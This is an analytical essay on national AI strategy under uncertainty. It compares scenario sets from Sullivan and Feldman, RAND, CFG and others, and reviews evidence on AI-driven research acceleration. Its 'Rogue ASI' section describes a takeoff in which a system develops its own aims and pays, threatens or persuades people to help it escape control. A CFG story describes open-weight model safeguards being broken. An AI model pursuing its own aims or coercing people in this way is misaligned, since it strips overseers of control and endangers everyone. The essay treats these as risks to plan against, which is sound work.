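# How nations should bet on AI when progress may stall, plateau or take off

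## What a national bet on AI is

A national bet on artificial intelligence (AI) is a commitment of money, computer chips, electricity, skilled people and diplomatic effort whose worth depends on how AI develops afterwards. A state may race to build the most capable systems, follow the leaders closely and concentrate on using such systems, try to slow development together with its rivals, or spend on protecting itself from the consequences. It has to choose without knowing how far or how fast AI will advance, and much of what it commits is hard to take back. A power station built next to a data centre cannot easily be moved, and an ally that gives up sales to China to support a chip embargo will expect something in return.

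In the United States, private companies put up most of the money. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan as much as $828 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), compared with the roughly $1 trillion the country is spending on defence this fiscal year. Most of the companies' capital spending goes to AI. Public funding is small by comparison. *The AI Balance of Power* (Segal) puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, and US private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024.

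Jake Sullivan, US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman argue in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI is a national bet because Washington steers the investment even though it doesn't own the laboratories. Export controls hold back the strongest foreign competitors, which raises the value of American firms. When senior officials call AI leadership a national priority, investors expect favourable rules and take more risk. The public also bears some of the loss if the investment fails, because a handful of technology companies make up a disproportionate share of the stock market and are borrowing more to build.

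### Three paths for the technology

In a *stall*, capability gains nearly stop soon, close to today's level, and investment falls. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, picture what 2030 would look like. AI systems quickly do many tasks that take a person hours, but they still make things up, so someone has to write detailed instructions and check the results. Firms go on finding uses for what already exists. The think tank CFG tells a similar story in CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*: AI hits technical limits, US investment dries up, and smaller, cheaper models that run on local machines spread instead. (CFG titles its scenario "Plateau", but progress stops so early in it that it belongs here.)

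AI keeps improving, so a stall that began now would leave behind better tools than the OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues describes. That paper used information up to October 2025. By February 2026, the best systems could finish software tasks that take a person about 12 hours on roughly half of their attempts, according to figures from the research organisation METR in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

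In a *plateau*, gains continue for some years and then level off short of *superintelligence*, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. By then the economy and the armed forces use AI widely. The OECD scenario in which progress continues to 2030 gives a fair picture of such a world. In it, a manager gives an AI system a goal and some limits, and the system does digital work that would take a professional a month. It still learns poorly on the job and copes badly with messy situations in the physical world. The Government Office for Science describes two versions of life at about this level of AI. In one, people stay involved in most tasks, new kinds of job appear and the economy booms. In the other, AI pushes people out of most tasks and the profits largely go overseas, so a country can lose even when the technology works well.

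In a *takeoff*, AI systems speed up AI research until capability rises rapidly to superintelligence. Better systems do more of the research that produces the next systems, so each generation takes less time than the one before. In the Government Office for Science's scenario, which stops short of a full takeoff, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. The economy grows substantially and job losses are widespread. Developers under pressure from competitors neglect safety, and systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend pose severe risks.

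Neither body assigns probabilities to its scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues found the evidence too limited to dismiss any of theirs, which range from progress halting near today's level to systems that broadly surpass people.

### The main strategies

In a *sprint*, a country prioritises reaching the next *frontier* over other national aims. The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time. Sullivan and Feldman describe the extreme case as a "Manhattan Project 2.0", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The government would mobilise public resources and perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It would extend export controls as far as it could enforce them. It would also guard the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a system behaves, because a thief who copies them gets the system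 without paying to train it. The government would still have to choose between one central project, which is easier to keep secret, and several competing laboratories, which may succeed sooner.

A country that chooses to *follow and adopt* copies advances soon after they appear, then spends its money on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms, government and other countries. To copy an advance, it might train a cheaper model to imitate the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation, or build on models whose developers have published the weights. To spread the technology, it might train civil servants, adapt hospital software or finance data centres for friendly states. The strategy's success depends on the *catch-up time*, how long a follower needs to match what the leader can do today.

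An *agreed slowdown* is a deal between rivals to limit development while they work on safety. Sullivan and Feldman consider one between the United States and China plausible because both have an interest in keeping control of superintelligent systems. But they think it would be fragile because the two sides distrust each other, compliance is hard to check, and whoever breaks the agreement may gain a great deal.

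*Investment in resilience* means preparing a country to withstand the threats AI makes possible, whoever built the AI. A government would strengthen its defences against cyberattack and engineered disease, and protect its power grid and military systems.

Governments mix these strategies, and some measures serve more than one. But the strategies soon conflict. Electricity and chips used to train the next model can't also be used to run the current one in schools and factories, and export rules that protect a lead can make it harder to sell American systems abroad.

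### Expected value and heavy tails

The standard way to compare uncertain choices is *expected value*: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a government can put $100 billion into a research programme with a 30% chance of producing $500 billion in benefits and a 70% chance of producing $20 billion. (The numbers are invented.) After subtracting the cost, the programme either gains $400 billion or loses $80 billion. Its expected value in billions is

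0.30 × 400 + 0.70 × (−80) = 120 − 56 = 64.

If spending the same money on the use of existing technology would bring a certain net gain of $50 billion, the research programme has the higher expected gain. But if its chance of success is five percentage points lower, at 25%, its expected gain in billions of dollars is 0.25 × 400 + 0.75 × (−80) = 40, which is less than the safe option's. An error of that size is small for a forecast about AI. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict progress even to 2030.

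The government will either gain $400 billion or lose $80 billion, and the $64 billion is only their probability-weighted average. An insurer with thousands of policies can rely on the average because its gains cover its losses. A country may get to choose its AI strategy only once or twice before the outcome is settled, so it can't count on good results to offset a bad one.

The average is even harder to use as a guide when outcomes have a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare, extreme results account for much of the average. Wealth has a heavy tail, since one billionaire in a full lecture hall can hold nearly all the money in it, but height does not, since the tallest person alive would hardly change the hall's average. A gamble that pays 1 with a probability of 99% and 10,000 with a probability of 1% has an expected value of 0.99 + 100, or about 101, and almost all of that comes from a result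 the gambler will probably never see. If the true probability of the big prize is half a percent, the expected value drops to about 51. The gambler would need to play a very large number of times to tell the two probabilities apart.

Takeoff could give a national bet on AI tails of this kind in both directions. It could bring enormous gains in wealth and science, or *catastrophe*, an outcome ruinous for all sides, such as permanent loss of human control over AI. A minister who thinks takeoff is unlikely may still find that it dominates the calculation, and there is no record of past takeoffs from which to estimate the odds.

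### Decisive strategic advantage

Much of the argument for sprinting rests on the idea that the winner would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term to the debate about AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the advantage had to be enough for "complete world domination". In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, sketched two ways such an advantage might arise. A superintelligent system might disable an adversary's military command through cyberattack, or it might keep improving itself until its owner's scientific lead became impossible to close. But Wang doubts that a lead would prove so decisive, since Chinese laboratories follow the American ones closely.

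The idea depends heavily on speed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explained why in *Superintelligence 7*, part of the online reading group on Bostrom's book run by KatjaGrace (2014). His example was a company with 0.01% of the world's resources, most of them useful for AI research. If that research suddenly became what mattered most, the company could have 90% of the resources that counted. If the same change came slowly, it would not matter much. Without rapid change, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

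Washington was worried about China before it became interested in Bostrom's vocabulary. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the worry to 2017, when China's State Council announced that it aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to Transformer, those controls were prepared partly by Jason Matheny, an official who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

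After the release of ChatGPT the following month, decisive strategic advantage became popular in US policy circles, along with two other ideas. "Short timelines" meant that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, was close. "Fast takeoff" meant that it would arrive suddenly. Together, the three ideas make a much stronger case for racing than any one does alone. A lasting advantage for the first country to build AGI is no reason to hurry if AGI is fifty years off, and slow progress gives the country in second place time to respond. But if all three ideas are right, almost any sacrifice to get there first looks acceptable. US policy settled on slowing China down by restricting its access to chips.

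It is harder to establish how far the ideas caused the policy. The chip controls came before ChatGPT, and so before the period when Transformer says these ideas caught on among officials. Its evidence for their influence is largely about who had worked where and who had funded whom. The article also argues that the race story is overstated, and it discloses that the outlet's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the think tanks the article credits with shaping the administration's views. Several officials under President Trump later rejected the premise that AGI was near and defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology.

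### Why the choice is a bet

Each strategy works well on some paths of AI progress and badly on others, and a wrong guess can do great harm. Sullivan and Feldman write that policies based on mistaken assumptions about AI "will waste resources and could cost the United States its lead."

If a country sprints and AI progress then plateaus, it will have spent years training ever larger models in the hope of a jump that never came. Meanwhile, a rival may have signed up customers across Asia and Africa with systems that are slightly worse but much cheaper and already built into the local phone network. The sprinter's data centres can still run existing models, so not all the money is lost. But the sprinter has missed the period when foreign governments and firms were deciding whose systems to depend on.

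A stall would be harsher, because the demand that justified the building might fall away too. Some investors already have doubts about the spending. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that 52% of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey expected at least one of the largest AI spenders to announce a cut within six months. Customers seem calmer. None of the 180 senior technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large US companies between May and July planned to reduce the AI budget. Neither group was forecasting what AI will be able to do. A government that has reorganised its power grid and its alliances around a sprint can't change course as quickly as an investor can sell shares.

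A nation makes the opposite mistake if it bets on following and adopting, and AI progress then takes off. If it planned to copy each advance within months, even that short a lag may expose it to a rival's cyber or military systems. If advanced models can speed up their own development, the gap may widen while the follower works to close it. Segal warns that in this case the middle powers now relying on diffusion would never catch up.

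An agreed slowdown sacrifices little in a stall, because there is little progress left to slow. On a plateau, it delays medicines and productivity gains that would have arrived safely. In a takeoff, it might prevent a catastrophe, or it might let whichever party cheats take the lead. The value of resilience depends least on the path AI takes, since a hospital with sound cyber defences is better off in all three cases, but resilience doesn't help a country win the race if winning turns out to matter.

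Governments, unlike roulette players, partly shape the conditions they are betting on. Tighter export controls can lengthen the time China needs to catch up. Beijing's decision to race or hold back will depend in part on how fast it thinks AI is advancing and how hard it expects catching up to be. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, China would start racing almost immediately.

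## Setting out the scenarios

To compare strategies, a government needs a list of futures to test them against. People with different futures in mind recommend different policies, often without saying what they have assumed. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, reported on exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing normal government procedures.

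Analysts often build the list by choosing a few large uncertainties and setting out two or more possible outcomes for each. Each combination of outcomes is a scenario. The analysts then drop the combinations that make no sense and work out what the government should do in each of the rest.

### The Sullivan and Feldman matrix

Sullivan and Feldman's January 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* combines three questions. One is whether AI will reach superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged". In a bounded world, progress plateaus, though perhaps only temporarily. Jagged systems may excel at mathematics or coding but still struggle with judgement or some kinds of physical work.

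Another question is how hard it is to catch up. It is easy if a rival can steal a model's weights, imitate its outputs or find ways to train well on older chips, but hard if the best systems depend on hardware, data and expertise that take years to build. The remaining question is whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on adoption. If it is concentrating on adoption, it might still release an occasional large model to signal progress and keep the United States spending on the frontier.

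Two answers to each of three questions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds.

| AI progress | Catching up | China | Policy for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a Manhattan Project-style mobilisation; push export controls to the limit; guard models and data centres; seek mutual restraint with Beijing |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Keep research spending high without an emergency effort; protect the lead; slow down where safety requires it; share access with allies selectively |
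| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively; match each advance with stronger cyber, biological and infrastructure defences; work with China to keep the technology from rogue states and terrorists |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Consider holding back; if racing, use the short lead to block others or to build defences; invest in robotics and exports |
| Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund long-term research and manufacturing; push adoption at home and in the armed forces; keep export controls, but don't let them hinder sales abroad |
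| Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use the comfortable lead for medicine, education and safety; export safe systems without rushing |
| Bounded | Easy | Racing | Make diffusion central to foreign policy; finance data centres abroad; publish or license safe models; rely less on export controls |
| Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Let expected revenue guide investment; make American and allied systems the default abroad |

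Comparing rows that differ in only one answer shows which policies depend on that answer. Suppose catching up is hard and China is racing. If superintelligence is within reach, the government may take emergency powers over industry. If AI is bounded, Sullivan and Feldman still want research money and industrial policy, but at a level the country can sustain for years. Their main safety concern changes too, from losing control of AI to people misusing it for biological, cyber or military attacks.

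The case for secrecy depends mostly on how easily rivals can catch up. A single, heavily guarded national project is an option when rivals can't easily copy its results. If copying is easy, the project offers little security, and private investors may pull out because they expect imitators to take the profits. In a bounded world where copying is easy and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman instead suggest publishing safe versions of important models so that other countries run those rather than Chinese ones.

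The value of export controls depends on why catching up is easy. If China has built its own supply of advanced chips, American chip controls are nearly useless. If Chinese firms are copying models or stealing them, the controls can still slow China down.

China's choice of whether to race matters most when superintelligence is possible. If superintelligence is also hard to copy and China holds back, the United States has room to slow down for safety without a treaty. China's choice matters much less when AI is bounded and easy to copy. In that case, the United States tries to get American systems adopted abroad whether or not China races, and if China does race, that mainly gives the US government another reason to keep funding frontier research.

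### How other sets divide the future

In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025) sorts experts into three camps. Sprinters think human-level AI is close and will give its first owner a lasting, probably permanent, advantage. Marathoners expect AI to change one industry after another, and skeptics think human-level AI is decades away if it comes at all. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) developed its scenarios with advice from 20 experts outside the AI industry.

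In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office held a workshop in Ottawa with about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) sets out the scenarios the group considered. RAND's researchers interviewed 26 people, mainly AI experts, for the scenarios in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025).

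| Set | What varies | Scenarios | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and Feldman | AI progress, ease of catching up, China's strategy | 8 | A stall; a separate world in which people lose control |
| Webster | How soon human-level AI arrives and how much it changes | 3 | Rapid progress that rivals can easily copy; loss of control |
| CFG | Nine yes-or-no factors, chiefly the speed of progress and how many developers lead | 5, with 10 endings | An arms race without automated AI research |
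| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Capability, controllability, number of leading developers | 5, chosen from 30 combinations | Ease of catching up as a separate factor; a rival that chooses not to race |
| Pavel and colleagues | How many actors develop AGI, and who gains power from it | 8 | Stall and plateau |

### Every scenario should change a choice

A government can merge two scenarios if it would do the same thing in both. Webster's three camps are easy to tell apart because each calls for different spending, and no defence budget could cover all three at once. If the sprinters are right, he writes, the United States should put AI ahead of every other long-term security investment, which could mean scrapping a new fighter aircraft or attack submarine. If the marathoners are right, running AI matters more than training it, so the country needs smaller data centres close to users. If the skeptics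 are right, it should buy more ships and long-range weapons.

The RAND set is harder to use this way. Half of each scenario is its result: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both or never arrives because development halts. A government chooses a policy to influence that result, so it can't take the result as given when testing the policy.

The RAND scenarios are more useful when read backwards, from an outcome to the conditions it requires, because officials can check each condition. In one scenario, several countries develop AGI and the democracies come out ahead. Pavel and colleagues list what would have to be true: the United States keeps its research lead, allies help restrict chips, developers make AGI reliable, and technical leadership brings a geopolitical advantage. They say it's unclear whether the last assumption holds, since a fast follower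 might gain as much.

The same report also points to a variable that Sullivan and Feldman don't use, which is whether AI favours attack or defence. In the scenario with the democracies ahead, AGI favours neither, and the United States lets it spread widely at home and among allies. In another scenario, AI is better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of development. If that reasoning is right, the balance between attack and defence should be added to the list of variables.

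A government can't include every variable that matters in its scenarios. CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine that could change major decisions and had little causal influence on one another. It dropped job losses, for example, because they would largely follow from how independently AI systems could work. Even nine yes-or-no factors produce 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG removed the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, then grouped the remaining ones whose differences didn't change the basic story.

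### A rival's decision is not a fact of nature

American policy can change China's decision about whether to race, but whether AI can reach superintelligence by improving itself is mostly a fact about the technology. The matrix presents both questions the same way, which makes this difference easy to forget, although Sullivan and Feldman are clear that Beijing would respond to events.

It is safer to list the possible worlds without China's decision on whether to race, and then ask how China would probably respond to each American strategy in each world. If the table includes that decision, an American strategy could change which row applies. For example, if superintelligence is possible, catching up is hard and China is holding back, an American planner might choose to sprint for an uncontested lead, but the sprint could persuade China to race. Washington also can't be sure which row it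 is in, because China could race in secret.

The ease of catching up needs similar care, since policy affects it too. A government thinking of loosening its chip controls shouldn't test the idea in a scenario where catching up is hard only because those controls are in force.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a plateau that governments create by jointly banning AGI. They think it would be difficult to maintain but could bring great prosperity with less danger than a plateau that arose by itself. It would last only as long as the governments kept to the ban, so it belongs among the strategies rather than the scenarios.

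CFG made the opposite mistake by ruling out a rival's decision in advance. It discarded combinations with a US–China arms race but no automated AI research, because it thought AI would probably not become such an urgent security concern without the rapid gains from such research. Sullivan and Feldman, by contrast, have China racing in two of their four bounded worlds.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. CFG used "racing" to mean a contest for decisive strategic advantage in which both governments have launched huge national projects, while Sullivan and Feldman define it more loosely. But a government can spend heavily on a breakthrough that never comes. The United States imposed chip controls in 2022, well before anyone had automated AI research. Leaving out the scenario in which a sprint ends in a plateau also makes sprinting look better than it is.

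### Missing cases can settle the answer

Some sets of scenarios leave out a case because they combine two beliefs. Webster's sprinters believe that human-level AI is near and that whoever gets it first will stay ahead, but Webster has no camp for someone who accepts only the first belief. Sullivan and Feldman include the future that person expects, and advise a country in it to build up its defences while continuing to race.

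To keep its list short, CFG also left out the case in which developers publish the weights of very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It thought this was possible but chose to concentrate on futures where misuse did follow. A ban on publishing such models would look too good if tested only against those futures, because they exclude the cases where the ban would only do harm.

The RAND researchers assume that AGI is possible and transformative, so their scenarios can help a government prepare for AGI but can't show what it would lose if it prepared and AGI didn't arrive. The Sullivan and Feldman matrix has a milder version of this gap, because even its bounded worlds contain impressive new uses of AI, and none is a stall. Webster's skeptics come closest to filling this gap.

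### A plateau after AI has become dangerous

Whether a plateau is safe depends on how capable AI has become before progress levels off. Pavel and colleagues cite OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If AI passes that point and then stops improving, the danger remains, and the tools get cheaper and spread.

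Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their version of this future the "Precarious Precipice". By 2030, AI systems can complete tasks that take an expert several hours or days, and millions of humanoid robots are at work. Many states and large companies have advanced models. A sudden advance might let one country find another's hidden nuclear missiles. Countries fall behind if they adopt AI too slowly, but adopting it too quickly puts unreliable systems in charge of finance, transport and defence. No country can easily settle on a sensible pace alone, because its competitors are under the same pressure.

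The people living through this plateau also don't know that it will last. Experts disagree about whether progress is slowing, and a single breakthrough could restart it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota therefore want governments to monitor AI research and prepare ways to pause it. If the plateau were mild, most of these measures would be an expensive precaution.

CFG's *The future of AI* includes a story about how the harm might spread even if AI never reaches general intelligence. In late 2027, an American company publishes the weights of a powerful model, with safeguards to stop people retraining it for malicious purposes. By December, researchers have broken the safeguards without weakening the model. Uncensored copies circulate online, and ransomware attacks overwhelm retailers, logistics networks and local governments. The United States, the EU and China hurriedly ban the publication of large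 models, but nobody can recall the existing copies.

The case matters for the matrix because Sullivan and Feldman's advice to publish models applies only to safe ones. If AI levels off after it has become dangerous, and people can remove the safeguards, there may be no safe version of a leading model to publish. A government that knew only that AI was bounded and easy to copy could mistakenly adopt a policy of publishing dangerous models.

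### A takeoff that nobody controls

In the scenario Cass-Beggs and da Mota call "Rogue ASI" (artificial superintelligence), some careful companies build safe systems or keep their systems confined, but less careful competitors overtake them. One of the competitors' systems develops its own aims. It cannot yet act in the physical world without people, so it pays, threatens or persuades them to help. By the time it can outthink humanity, it is probably too late to stop it.

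If no one can control the system, the nationality of the company that built it makes no difference. Winning the race to build it is then worth nothing, and stopping a rival's project does not help if one's own is just as dangerous. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend international agreements to prevent such a system from being built. As a last resort, they want plans to isolate or destroy the data centre where it runs, and even to shut down much of the internet.

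They think humans are highly unlikely to be able to control superintelligence, at least if it comes soon. They still include two scenarios in which it is controllable, because some companies and policymakers are counting on that. Pavel and colleagues are less definite and say researchers are still debating the problem. A government can plan for both controllable and uncontrollable superintelligence without settling that debate.

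Sullivan and Feldman take loss of control seriously, but they treat it as a hazard within their worlds rather than as a separate world. They suggest that if superintelligence proves to be within reach, analysts could drop the possibility of bounded AI and add the question of whether superintelligence will be beneficial or dangerous.

By then, the laboratories may be too close to the goal for governments to hold them back. Whether people can control superintelligence also matters directly in deciding whether to start a sprint, so it makes sense to ask that sooner. Splitting each of the four superintelligence worlds on this question would increase the total from eight worlds to twelve. One extra world may be enough, since Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect much the same result whether there is one uncontrolled system or several.

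These changes need not make the list longer than the original. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect companies in most countries to catch up with the frontier if progress stalls, so a stall needs only one scenario, as does an uncontrolled takeoff. A mild plateau, a dangerous plateau and a controlled takeoff each need two, one where catching up is easy and one where it is hard, which brings the total to eight. The list doesn't include China's decision to race or hold back, so a planner has to judge how Beijing would respond to each strategy in each scenario.

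## Estimating the odds of each path

A government needs a probability for each scenario before it can compare strategies. The easiest approach is to set odds for the three paths first, then divide each path's probability among its scenarios. Because there are no past takeoffs to count, analysts start with a judgement and revise it as evidence comes in. Some of that evidence consists of *signposts*, observable events that analysts agree in advance will count in favour of one scenario over another.

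A signpost helps only if it is more likely on one path than on another. Record sales at an AI company would be expected in both a plateau and a takeoff, so they barely help to tell those two apart, but they would be surprising in a stall. An AI system that designed a much better successor without extra computing power would be surprising on a plateau, so it would be better evidence of a takeoff.

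### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of progress is METR's *time horizon*. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times their successful attempts. An AI system then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to show how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which the system usually finishes several times faster.

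*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year.

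In May 2026, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. The curve can show where success drops to half only if the system fails on a fair number of tasks. Once the system solves most of the longest tasks, the halfway point lies beyond nearly all the data, and a few results can shift it a lot.

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This update used much longer and more open-ended tasks, and also looked at work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were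 also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. This is much harder for a skill such as choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any individual horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic timing error could make an individual horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more capable people, which could change the trend.

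A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is harder to achieve from some starting points than from others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily with length beyond that. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold gains.

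Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can keep rising after any single test becomes too easy, but a point on it is hard to interpret in practical terms. Analysts sometimes convert points into time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a rule of thumb that each doubling of the 80% horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds four times out of five, has come with a rise of about five points. Using Anthropic's own version of the index, Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that the best available models could finish tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the past relationship between points and time horizons still holds for much stronger models.

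### What the laboratories see

Takeoff depends on AI doing AI research, so records of that work are more direct evidence than benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, covers the company's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In October they completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. It varied with the type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

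Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that the agents could handle tasks of only about 16 minutes at an 80% success rate, even after he allowed for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Google's figure was about nine minutes. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

The two accounts are compatible because they use different success rates. An agent that fails half the time can still be worth using if a researcher can check its work quickly. But takeoff would eventually require agents that can run a research programme unsupervised, and those need to be far more reliable.

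A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if task length doubles every four months. Naam's more damaging finding is that AI is improving more slowly on real research than on benchmarks. If the rates were equal, the gap would only delay takeoff. From June to October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. But that is a short period, and OpenAI changed its method between its September and November reports.

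At Anthropic, by contrast, progress appears to have sped up. After METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put progress at about twice the earlier rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the earlier period was March 2024 to October 2025, and METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

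Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The public evidence is weaker. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that someone could reasonably conclude from released models alone that there was one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, a reading that only the unreleased models rule out.

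METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. But Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. More staff or more computing power for experiments could speed up progress even if training compute grew no faster, so METR's finding doesn't settle how much AI contributed.

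Under its safety policy, Anthropic reaches the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic has not said that it has met this threshold, but the filing for its stock market listing said it "may imminently meet" it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks the company already has.

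METR acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a doubling from that baseline easier to reach. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis.

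### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

In a takeoff, AI keeps increasing the pace of research, so a doubling of that pace is not enough by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this kind of takeoff a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

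Their basic model follows two quantities. Algorithmic efficiency is high when developers need little computing power to train a model to a given level. Capability is what the resulting model can do. Better algorithms make future discoveries easier or harder, and they also produce more capable models, which help with the search. The authors measure each effect as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates on its own if

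(effect of efficiency on discovery) + (effect of capability on discovery × effect of efficiency on capability) > 1.

If a 10% rise in efficiency raises the rate of discovery by more than 10%, the next percentage gain is larger and growth speeds up. If it raises discovery by less than 10%, growth gradually slows. With made-up elasticities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the total is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, which is below 1, so the feedback loop fades. If AI became twice as useful for discovery, the total would be 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, and the loop would sustain itself.

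Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on Epoch's index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9% per point. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies partly on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so it could pass 15% soon.

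Their paper came out in September, before METR's report on Anthropic. Cotra argues that the speed-up METR found implies a roughly tenfold gain in individual researchers' productivity. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving algorithms takes both labour and experiments, which need computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to become about four to nine times as productive, the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra's estimate is slightly higher because it also allows for the easy discoveries running out.

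Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, about 12 times, in informal polls, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence, so they add little support. Cotra expects better models to speed researchers up further, and her naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. But her arithmetic also shows that the whole process is hard to speed up. If doubling the pace of progress takes a tenfold gain in labour, doubling it again will take a much larger gain.

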